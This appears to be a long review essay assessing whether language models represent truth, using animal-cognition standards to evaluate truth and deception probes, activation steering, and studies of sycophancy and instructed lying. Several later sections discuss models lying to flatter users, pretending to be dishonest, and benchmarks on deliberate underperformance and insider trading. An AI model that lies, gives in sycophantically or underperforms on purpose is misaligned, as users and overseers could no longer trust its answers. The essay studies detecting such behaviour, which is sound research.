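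To try out its principles, *Position* tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on transitive inference, which means concluding from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" that A is bigger than C. The model was always right on short lists. It scored 97 percent with seven animals in order of size and 92 percent with random strings of characters. When the prompt ranked the animals in the reverse of their real order, it scored 78 percent, as one might expect if it relied partly on animal sizes learned in training. Like people, pigeons and monkeys, it was more accurate when the items were further apart in the list.

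In the last version, the prompt no longer contained "bigger than" or any similar expression. The model saw pairs of unrelated words, chose one word from each pair and learned whether it was correct. Within three to five trials, it had mastered each of the six neighboring pairs in a hidden order of seven words. On pairs it had not seen together, it scored 40 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. *Position* concludes that GPT-4o had no general ability to make transitive inferences. The evidence for a fragile ability is good, but the model may have failed the last version because it never noticed that there was an order. A fair follow-up would tell it that there is one, or let it reason at length before it answers. The use standard also requires evidence of which internal states produced the answers, which a study of behavior alone cannot provide.

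### Reading and altering a model's internal states

Povinelli objected that in animal experiments, a learned rule and a concept can produce the same behavior. With a model, researchers can look for differences in what produces the behavior. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can record every activation, change it and observe the effect on the output. Researchers can also start each test with the model in the same state. An animal may learn from the test, while a model with fixed weights can judge a thousand versions of a sentence in separate conversations without any affecting the others.

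In a typical intervention, the model processes a statement such as "75 is bigger than 50", and the researcher replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − c·d

where d is the truth direction and c determines how far the activation moves toward the false end. The remaining layers then run as usual. If the model now calls the statement false, the change affected something that the answer depends on. The effect should extend beyond questions about truth. Moving the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" in the same way should make the model less likely to recommend one.

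Results are harder to predict in such experiments than in experiments on grammar. If a researcher changes the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". The expected effect of changing a belief depends on the model's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help a system whose goal is to deceive as much as one whose goal is to be honest. This suggests a demanding test of the use standard: instruct a model to lie, then reverse its truth representation. If the model uses that representation to construct its lies, it should start producing true statements.

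Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn against assuming that a model uses a feature just because it can be decoded. An intervention can show that the model uses the feature, but it does not establish what the feature represents. Reversing a representation of what most people believe, rather than what is true, would also change many of a model's answers.

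Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that a representation of either belief or acceptance could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, as a lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the purposes of a trial. Both states guide action, are fairly coherent, and can concern any subject. People tell them apart by changing the circumstances, because belief responds to evidence and otherwise stays the same, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede also cite work in which probes of a model trained on moves in the board game Othello gave very different results depending on whether researchers labeled the squares as black and white or as "mine" and "yours", so the labels that seem natural to a researcher may not be the ones that fit the model.

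They conclude that research should begin with behavior in varied contexts and then turn to mechanisms. Herrmann and Levinstein started with mechanisms because they thought models' behavior was too limited to reveal beliefs. That reason is weaker now, because models search the web, run code and send emails, and because Smolin and Wilder found evidence of degrees of belief from behavior alone. But behavior without internal evidence would not answer Povinelli's objection. The two kinds of evidence are most informative together, when researchers alter an internal state and then watch the model in situations where truth and its confounds would lead to different behavior.

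### Test items the model may have seen

An experimenter can show a pigeon a picture it has never seen, but guaranteeing that a statement is new to a language model is much harder, because companies rarely disclose their training text. Even a new wording may not help, because the model may use what Mitchell calls "approximate retrieval", working out an answer from similar questions and answers in its training text without having the general ability that the test is meant to measure. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that changing the names in a familiar puzzle hardly makes it novel, but nobody has a principled account of how much novelty is enough.

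Extensive training data doesn't make every success suspect. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, distinguishes between checking how far a test overlaps with the training data, which is good practice, and dismissing any result because the model has read so much. That reasoning would also discredit mathematicians, who learned by working through similar problems.

Truth tests face a further difficulty because they need statements that are new to the model but rely on facts it has read about. One solution is to combine facts that people rarely mention together. "Mars has fewer moons than a tricycle has wheels" is true, and a model could know both numbers without having seen the sentence. A probe might fail on it simply because the model did not make the comparison. To check, researchers can ask the model for an immediate answer, without written reasoning. If the model is reliably right about such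 statements while the probe is wrong, the failure counts against the claim that the probe has found the model's representation of truth. If the model is wrong too, the failure is little evidence against that claim.

### Are the standards too strict?

Millière and Rathkopf extend Buckner's warning about underrating animals to language models. One of the two forms of the mistake they describe is to treat every failure as a lack of ability when something else may have interfered. Models often do worse when asked which of two sentences is better English than when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Explaining a judgment about grammar is a separate task from being sensitive to grammar. A model may also fail because it had too little computation before answering. In networks trained on a simple kind of arithmetic,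 memorized answers can interfere for a while even after the networks have formed a general method.

The fairness standard exists to prevent this mistake, but it could become an excuse for any failure. A proposed excuse should therefore have to pass a control test, just as a killjoy explanation does. For example, Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT models puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" and then changed the order of the alphabet. People did about as well as before, and the models did much worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without tools. If that explains the failure, models that can run code to do the counting should solve the puzzles, and the excuse should be rejected if they still can't.

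The other mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to deny a model an ability because it does the task differently from people. They argue that human thinking is a good place to start looking, but that resembling it should not be a necessary condition for having an ability, even though models learn from human text. For example, a model that adds by an unfamiliar method can still add if the method is general.

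The error standard is most exposed to this criticism. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that this may tell us something essential about concepts. But odd errors alone are not enough to show that a model lacks a concept. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although Noah built the ark. Grzankowski and colleagues use this example to argue that isolated failures rarely show that an ability is missing. They add that it is often unclear which features of a human ability are essential to it and which merely accompany it in humans.

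Part of the standard for truth comes from logic, because a statement and its negation can't both be true, whatever kind of system is judging them. A model that often accepts both has a problem with truth. Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" may only be a result of how the model splits text into tokens. The standard can therefore allow errors no human would make, as long as they don't concern what truth requires. It should also allow occasional contradictions, because people contradict themselves too.

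Gilestro complains more broadly that some critics would not accept any evidence. He recalls that as crows showed new feats of tool use, skeptics explained them first as instinct, then as conditioning, then as a specialized adaptation. He challenges critics of AI to commit in advance to a result that would change their minds. The result must be measurable and must count equally for a human or an animal.

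The five standards can meet these conditions if researchers fix the pass marks in advance and test people on the same statements. The control standard is the weak point, because a critic can always suggest another confound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reasonable view that support for a hypothesis grows with the number and plausibility of the alternatives researchers have eliminated. A critic should therefore have to name the confound and say where it predicts a different result.

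Shanahan's observation that a language model only predicts sequences does not meet this requirement. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that an explanation can replace a mental-state explanation only if it competes with it and is better. The two need not compete here, because predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" may involve doing arithmetic, just as a person's decision may involve neurons firing. The hypothesis that a supposed truth direction tracks how often people write a statement does compete with a mental-state explanation, because it predicts high scores for falsehoods that people often write.

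A skeptic could accept that a model meets all five standards and still doubt that its states are about the world, since it has learned from text without perceiving or acting on most of what the text describes. Gilestro considers this objection legitimate and unsettled. The standards do not settle it either, because they test how a model's states relate to the truth of statements, and someone who thinks reference requires perception will want a different kind of evidence.

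### Do animal methods suit a system built from language?

*Position* considers the objection that models depend so heavily on language and on vast amounts of data that comparing them with animals is pointless. It answers that the same methods have already worked for an enormous variety of species. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because none of those species learned from text written by people who already had the concepts in question. Unlike a crow, a model could pass a test of causal reasoning because it was trained on descriptions of how people reason about causes.

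Because of this difference, researchers have another simpler explanation to rule out, but they can do so in the same way as the others. The method doesn't require an animal subject. Voudouris and colleagues mention programs that identified objects in photographs about as well as people did, but whose accuracy collapsed when researchers changed the images in ways no human could see. Like Pfungst, the researchers found a condition under which the two explanations of a high score predicted different results.

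The tasks themselves carry over less well. *Position* favors tests that use as little language as possible, to separate understanding from fluency. That can work for transitive inference, which wasps and rats can attempt, but truth is a property of statements, so a test for a concept of truth has to include them. Researchers can still prevent fluency from giving away the answer, for example by pairing "Seven is larger than two" with "Two is larger than seven." Both contain the same words, so a system that responds only to which words are present cannot tell them apart.

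## The first truth probes: new topics and negated sentences

A probe fitted to human labels can only learn from statements people can label. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that would still work where people are mistaken or cannot check the answer. A model may repeat people's misconceptions if it learns to imitate them, or state errors that raters miss if it learns to earn good ratings. The researchers therefore looked for truth in the activations without using true/false labels to fit the probe.

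### A search without labels

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on logic. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be. The researcher takes a yes/no question such as "Are cats mammals?", adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and records the model's activation for each. These activations differ partly because the last words differ. To remove that difference, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then gives the "Yes" copy a probability p₁ of being true and the "No" copy a probability p₂. Fitting adjusts the probe to minimize this quantity, averaged over all the questions:

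loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the term on the right penalizes the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero.

| p₁ | p₂ | (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² | min(p₁, p₂)² | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
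| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so a perfectly fitted probe may have all its answers reversed. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so no probe can score below 50 percent, and a useless one scores about 50 percent.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions, which included the sentiment of film reviews, the topics of news articles and the endings of short stories. Excluding one model that had trained on most of these sets, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for answers taken from the models' own output probabilities and 83.7 percent for a probe fitted with labels. CCS probes also worked on tasks other than the one used to fit them.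 Those fitted to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 percent.

Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with a series of incorrectly answered questions. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80. A footnote mentions that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar format of the prompt may have caused the drop, even though it looked as if the probe had found what the model "knew" when its answers were different.

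### Testing on a new topic

Four months later, Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, approached the problem more directly by using labels. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made false statements by replacing a value in a table of facts with one from another row, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. Their probe was a neural network with three hidden layers, which can detect more complicated patterns than a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic.

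On new topics, the probe averaged 71 percent accuracy for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83 percent for Meta's Llama-2-7B, using the best layer of each model. On Llama-2-7B it reached 92 percent for cities but only 69 percent for chemical elements, perhaps because the model's training data contained less about them. Asking OPT-6.7b about the statements directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave at most 57 percent on any topic. Azaria and Mitchell also scrambled the labels to check whether the probe could memorize its training data. It reached 62.5 percent on that data with scrambled labels, compared with 86.4 percent with the real ones.

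This did test transfer, but only weakly, because the statements have more in common than being true or false. The two things mentioned in a true statement from one of the tables are associated with each other, like "hydrogen" and "1", while those in a false statement usually aren't. A probe that detected only this association would therefore transfer from cities to inventions without detecting truth.

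Azaria and Mitchell tested one simpler explanation, that the probe tracks the probability the model assigns to a sentence. On 17 sentences of their own, the probe's scores often disagreed with the model's probabilities. OPT-6.7b assigned "The Earth is flat" a much higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", while the probe scored the first at 0.03 and the second at 0.62. The probe did less well on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated. Its accuracy was at most 64 percent with the usual cutoff, and it classified about 70 percent of the sentences as true, which led Azaria and Mitchell to suggest that it might be classifying any plausible sentence as true.

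Only two of the 17 sentences contain a negation: "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". The probe correctly gave both low scores, since both are false. But a probe that lowered its score for any negated sentence would have done the same. Distinguishing between these two kinds of probe requires negated sentences that are true.

### What happened when the sentences contained "not"

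Levinstein and Herrmann ran this test in the summer of 2023. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for LLaMA 30b, a larger model, and confirmed that it did well on new topics. Then they negated statements about companies and scientific facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The table gives the range of accuracy over the three layers they used.

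| Topic | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after wider fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The first two columns of scores come from probes fitted to plain statements on other topics. The last column comes from probes also fitted to the plain versions of the test statements and to negated statements from the other topic in the table. Their training data therefore included both the relevant facts and the word "not", but they still did little better than guessing.

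Scores below 50 percent are more informative than scores at chance. A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify each negated statement the same way as the plain one, so if it classified 82 percent of the plain scientific facts correctly, it would classify roughly 18 percent of their negations correctly. The actual scores lie between that and chance, so the probes apparently responded in large part to something that stays the same when "not" is added, such as the association between the earth and orbiting the sun. Accepting both a statement and its negation is also the clearest way to fail the error standard. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes were probably finding only a feature that correlates with truth in the data used to fit them, rather than a representation of truth.

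CCS did poorly on negated sentences, even though its definition uses negation. Its accuracy on pairs of plain and negated sentences was between 50 and 57 percent, although its loss was close to zero. Judging by the average probabilities, the probe in two of the three layers gave nearly every plain sentence a probability above 0.95 and nearly every negated one a probability below 0.05. It had learned to detect the word "not", which is enough to minimize the loss because each pair contains one sentence with "not" and one without. Subtracting each group's average activation was supposed to prevent this but didn't.

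### Why the loss cannot single out truth

A better way of removing the word "not" from the activations would not solve the underlying problem. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes/no property of the questions, not just truth, can reach the lowest possible loss. Take any property, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, let k be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest, and set p₁ = k and p₂ = 1 − k. The two always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero for every question.

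Stricter coherence requirements would rule out some of these properties but not the most troublesome ones. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to one. The same holds for any property in place of "commonly believed".

The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express many of them, and fitting might happen to favor truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film-review prompts and fitted probes to the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50 percent, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In another version, the prompt described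 Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion, which the experimenters had chosen at random. The probes then predicted her opinion rather than whether the review was positive.

These experiments don't show that Chinchilla lacked the correct information. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations, they could see a division between positive and negative reviews, as well as a larger one between the added words, which was the one CCS found. The experiments are therefore evidence against CCS, but they leave open whether Chinchilla had a representation of truth that a better method could find.

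### Separating truth from probable text

In October 2023, Marks and Tegmark returned to labeled data, using statements designed to rule out simpler explanations. Each of their datasets used a fixed template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" or "x is larger than y". They added versions with "not" and versions that reversed the relation, such as "x is smaller than y". A revised version of the study covers Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

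In the two larger models, probes fitted to number comparisons correctly classified more than 95 percent of the statements about Spanish translations. The two kinds of statement share almost no words, and comparing numbers is quite different from translating a word. Fitting probes to statements together with their opposites generally improved transfer. The probes also generalized better in larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, with true statements of one kind lying toward the same end as false statements of the other. In the largest model, they separated in the same direction.

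Negated sentences also let Marks and Tegmark test whether the probes followed how probable the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, though it makes the sentence false. They measured the correlation between the truth of a statement and the probability the model gave it. A correlation runs from 1, when two quantities rise together, to −1, when one rises as the other falls. It was 0.85 for the plain statements about cities and 0.95 for the plain translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. A probe that followed probability would therefore tend to get the negated statements wrong.

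Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes to detect probable text. They collected text that states no facts, ended each piece with either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable, and fitted the probes to tell the two endings apart. These probes did well on plain statements about translations, but worse than chance where probable statements tended to be false. Probes fitted to plain and negated statements about cities, however, transferred well to negated statements about translations. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the models represent information about truth beyond how plausible a text is. This is good evidence against one simpler explanation, that truth probes detect only plausibility, and more recent studies have tested that explanation in other ways.

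### Changing the model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use the information that the probes detect. To choose which activations to alter, they gave the 13-billion-parameter model a prompt that asked whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true. They then replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from a prompt about Toronto, and recorded how far the model's answer shifted from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". Replacing the activations at the end of the sentence had a large effect, which suggests that they hold information about the sentence as a whole.

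For the main experiment, they shifted those activations along a truth direction and asked the model about Spanish translations, a topic they had not used to find the direction. They measured the model's verdict as P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the probability it gave to answering "TRUE" minus the probability it gave to "FALSE", and calculated

effect = (shifted false − false) / (true − false)

where each term is the average verdict for that group of statements. Suppose the average is 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and that the shift raises the false ones to 0.56. The effect is then (0.56 + 0.8) / 1.6 = 0.85. An effect of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and 1 means that the model now accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. The same calculation works for making true statements look false.

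The table gives effects for the 13-billion-parameter model. The "difference of averages" method subtracts one average activation from the other. For the last row, Marks and Tegmark used the probable and improbable endings in place of true and false statements.

| Source of the direction | Method | False made to look true | True made to look false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
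| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic probe | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two directions from the cities data classified the translations about equally well, but one had roughly twice the effect of the other, so accuracy was a poor guide to what the model used. The last row complicates the claim about truth. Shifting activations toward "probable text" also changed the model's verdicts a good deal, even though that direction generally distinguishes true statements from false ones poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because true translations are nearly always the probable ones, but they list it among the questions they could not answer. An experiment on negated translations, where probable statements are mostly false, would have separated the two explanations better.

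Other researchers had already altered activations to make models more truthful, but Marks and Tegmark differed in testing their intervention on statements unlike those used to find the direction. Theirs was the first of these four studies to address the use standard, since Burns and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell, and Levinstein and Herrmann had not altered any activations. It also built the control standard into its data and tested transfer, but it met each standard only partly. The control covered probable text but not common belief, and the behavior that changed was the answer to an explicit question about truth. A model that had merely learned to sort sentences when asked might behave in the same way, without using that information to give advice or make decisions.

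### One direction for truth and one that reverses

Marks and Tegmark had found that training on negated sentences helps, and in 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed an explanation for why plain sentences alone are not enough. They argued that true and false statements separate along two directions. True statements lie at the same end of the first, the general truth direction, whether or not they contain "not". On the second, true plain statements lie at one end and true negated statements at the other. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* describes this as a shared representation that takes up more than one dimension.

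Four invented activations show how this produces the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found. In each pair, the first number is the position along the general direction and the second is the position along the reversing direction. As before, a statement's score is w·h, where w is the direction in the column heading. A positive score means "true".

| Statement | Truth | Activation | Score along (2, 4) | Score along (2, 0) |
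|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan. | false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | true | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France. | false | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

With only the plain statements, subtracting (−1, −2) from (1, 2) gives the direction (2, 4), which sorts the plain statements perfectly but gets both negated ones wrong. With all four statements, the true ones average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0). The second coordinate, which reverses under negation, has canceled out, and this direction sorts all four correctly.

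The number on the right is 2 in both sentences about France and −2 in both sentences about Japan. It could therefore record that Paris and France belong together, a feature that "not" doesn't change and that a model could represent without a concept of truth. Marks and Tegmark had suggested "close association" as such a feature. That would explain why the early probes did so well on plain statements from new topics and so badly on negated ones.

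The general direction is harder to explain by association alone. Suppose the model represented only two things, whether Paris and the country named in the sentence belong together and whether the sentence contains "not". The sentence is true if the two belong together and there is no "not", or if they don't belong together and there is. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of these two features gets all four cases right. If a linear probe can still sort plain and negated statements by truth on topics it wasn't fitted to, the model has probably combined the features itself. The model would then be computing more than association, but this wouldn't establish that the general direction represents truth as such, since it might not extend to other kinds of statement.

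The two-direction account also predicts when a probe fitted to plain statements will carry over. Let a be the size of the general part and b the size of the reversing part. The true plain statement is then (a, b), the false one is (−a, −b), and the fitted direction is (2a, 2b). The true negated statement (a, −b) gets the score

2a·a + 2b·(−b) = 2(a² − b²)

The score is positive, and therefore correct, only if a is larger than b. In the table, a was 1 and b was 2, so the probe failed. If b were 0.5, the score would be 1.5 and the probe would succeed. If a and b were equal, the score would be zero, which favors neither answer. Real activations vary far more than this, but the calculation shows that a model may have a general truth direction and still fail the test with "not" because the reversing direction is stronger.

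### Is the probe at fault, or the model?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the balance between the two directions depends on the model. They used eight models from Meta's Llama series, four of which had post-training. For each of six topics, they fitted four kinds of probe to plain statements and tested the probes on the negations of those statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

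| Model, with and without post-training | Topics on which the probes carried over to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 without, 6 of 6 with |

In the more capable models, the kind of probe they used made almost no difference. They take this as evidence that a simple probe is good enough when a model represents truth consistently, and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probing method. They also note that the direction for plain statements and the general direction become more alike as models become more capable, which in the example means that b shrinks relative to a.

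To check that the probes had not created the separation, Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and fitted probes to statements about animals. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The separation must therefore come from training, but so would a feature such as association.

Their bar for success is low. An AUROC of 0.51 would count, though it is hardly better than guessing, so "6 of 6" means only that the probes never failed outright, not that they did as well on negations as on plain statements. The strict version of the transfer standard that Katz and colleagues apply to animals would require equal scores. The eight models differ in training data as well as capability, and they all come from one company. Still, the trend agrees with what Marks and Tegmark found across three sizes of Llama 2.

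The trend matters for the fairness standard because it limits what we can conclude from one model's failure. LLaMA 30b failed the test with "not" when Levinstein and Herrmann probed it, but inferring that language models in general cannot represent truth across negation would be a mistake, just as it was a mistake to infer from pigeons trained on eight pictures that pigeons cannot learn the concept of sameness. The test may also have been hard on LLaMA 30b because Levinstein and Herrmann read its activations in the last nine of its 60 layers. Azaria and Mitchell got their best result for Llama-2-7B from the middle layer and their worst from the last one, and Bao and colleagues found the clearest separation in most of their models well before the end.

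We also learn little from a probe's failure on negated statements if the model itself misjudges them. Bao and colleagues ranked their models by general benchmarks, which don't show whether the weaker models misjudged these statements. Asking each model about the same statements would show whether it did.

However, their finding does not support the earlier probes. Azaria and Mitchell's best average on new topics, 83 percent, came from Llama-2-7B. Bao and colleagues tested four probes on that model, including a network of the same type as Azaria and Mitchell's, and none generalized to negated sentences on any topic.

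## Transfer across kinds of truth and harder statements

Changing the topic from cities to Spanish words, or adding "not", still leaves a plain statement of fact that a model can recall. Someone with the concept of truth can also apply it to stories, proofs and moral judgments, and to claims that take work to check. Two studies from 2026 tested whether truth probes transfer to such statements.

### Five kinds of truth

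Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, collected true and false statements of five kinds.

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Water is a compound with the formula H₂O. | Water is a compound with the formula CO₂. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100. | 99 < 90. |
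| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical (about telling a jury the correct information) | This is not wrong. | This is wrong. |

They adapted the ethical statements from an existing dataset. For the rest, they had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write true statements and then turn them into false ones. They presented each statement as a chatbot's reply and fitted linear probes to the activations of Meta's post-trained Llama-3.3-70B. Probes fitted to one kind of statement had an AUROC above 0.95 on that kind and also did well on the other four. For example, probes fitted to definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones.

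This is wider transfer than the earlier studies found, but association could explain some of it. Captain America is associated with Steve Rogers, as Paris is with France. Association alone would not help a probe classify "Peter Pan cannot fly", but Gemini made the false statements by negating true ones, so "not" is usually a sign of falsehood in this data. The data should contain few true statements with "not", such as "Captain America's real name is not Tony Stark". Without such statements, a probe can rely on a weighted sum that raises its score for associated things and lowers it for "not". Marks and Tegmark's data did include true statements of this kind. The ethical statements are harder to explain in this way, because "This is not wrong" is true of some actions and false of others.

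Ying and colleagues also chose the layer and the type of probe that transferred best among the five kinds, so those scores are probably slightly too high.

### Flattering lies and expected lies

The same probes did much worse on two kinds of lying. One was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Ying and colleagues asked Llama science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and recorded its answers. They then asked again with a message in which the user claimed to be an expert, such as a physics professor at Stanford, and named an answer. The model switched from its own answer to the user's in 8.5 percent of cases, which the researchers counted as lies. They paired each lie with an honest reply to the same question, given when the user had named the model's original answer.

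For the other kind, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and followed the instruction with true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection. They counted the *true* statements as lies because the user expects falsehoods.

Probes fitted to the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both sets. For the dishonest speaker, the labels count a true statement as a "lie", so a probe that followed the facts would have scored close to 0. Relabeling the statements by factual correctness changes 0.55 to 0.45, which is just as close to chance, so under this prompt the probes followed neither the facts nor the speaker's honesty. There was some transfer in the other direction, as probes fitted to the dishonest speaker scored 0.28 on the five kinds, or 0.72 with the labels reversed. These probes had apparently captured something about factual correctness that partly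 carried over.

The interpretation of the sycophancy result depends on whether the model was lying. If it changed its mind because an apparent expert disagreed, it took the new answer to be true, and there is no reason to expect its activations to mark the reply as false. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, present evidence that this often happens. They took questions that four frontier models answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models adopted that answer more often when the claim came from a credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it was the user's own belief. It also made little difference whether the user or only an independent grader would see the reply, whereas a model trying to flatter the user should give in less often when the user won't see it. Llama's behavior fits this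 explanation, since its users introduced themselves as experts and it gave in less often when it was confident or had been right.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues the opposite, based on experiments on twelve open models. When Pandey switched off a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in the smallest Gemma model, it agreed with users' false beliefs 81 percent of the time instead of 28. Its accuracy on isolated statements hardly changed. Those heads seem to carry a signal that the user is wrong, which the model needs to disagree. Replying to Ying and colleagues, Pandey also reports that with more tightly controlled wording, probes fitted to sycophancy prompts scored 0.83 to 0.85 on ordinary false statements in three models, and 0.61 in a fourth. But these probes detect whether the *user's* claim is wrong, before the model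 has replied. A model could represent that error without representing its own agreement as false. Until researchers can distinguish a lie from a change of mind in these cases, the score of 0.55 on sycophancy is only weak evidence against a general representation of truth.

Post-training seems to weaken transfer to sycophancy. Ying and colleagues also tested base models, which have not had post-training. Probes fitted to the four kinds other than ethical reached 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of two Llama models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In Qwen models, a similar change appeared only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily. They suggest that post-training moves sycophancy away from other falsehoods in activation space, and that this may be why chat models are more sycophantic. But post-training could also cause both changes separately.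 Reversing the shift in a chat model and measuring its sycophancy would help distinguish these explanations.

### Fitting a probe to every domain at once

A single probe fitted to all the domains did well on each of them, including both kinds of lying. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has a general truth direction, which probes fitted to one domain fail to find.

They tested this probe by five-fold cross-validation, fitting it to four-fifths of the data and testing it on the rest, until each fifth had served as the test. Each test statement was absent from the fitting data but came from a domain included in it. This is like testing a pigeon on new displays of familiar pictures, where a separate rule for each picture works as well as the general rule.

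A probe can succeed in many domains by adding up a separate direction for each one. Suppose a model represents truth in a different coordinate of its activations for each domain, as in this invented example.

| Domain | True | False | Scores along (1, 1, 0) | Scores along (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| Replies to users | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
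| Stories | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) | 0 and 0 | 1 and −1 |

A probe fitted to cities and replies finds the direction (1, 1, 0), which cannot sort stories at all. Adding stories to the fit gives (1, 1, 1), which sorts all three kinds. Yet nothing in this model represents what the true statements have in common. Ying and colleagues raise a similar possibility when they discuss why their general direction has so little influence on the model's answers.

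*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much a probe can improve when the data used to fit it include the test domain. Models played a game in which they had to tell an ally the value of a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. In one model, probes fitted only to conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals, while probes fitted to both kinds of conversation had 1.000. Because the latter probes had seen labeled conversations with rivals, Jayabahu concludes only that a linear probe can still recover the true bit. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports smaller differences. Deception probes scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three new scenarios, while probes fitted to each scenario's own data scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869.

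To test transfer, researchers would have to leave a domain out of the joint fit and then test the probe on it. Ying and colleagues do not report such a test for either kind of lying or for any of the five kinds of truth. Their closest evidence may be the joint probe's performance on three older benchmarks, which they don't list among its training data. These involve insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play. But the joint probe did only about as well on them as the best probe fitted to a single domain.

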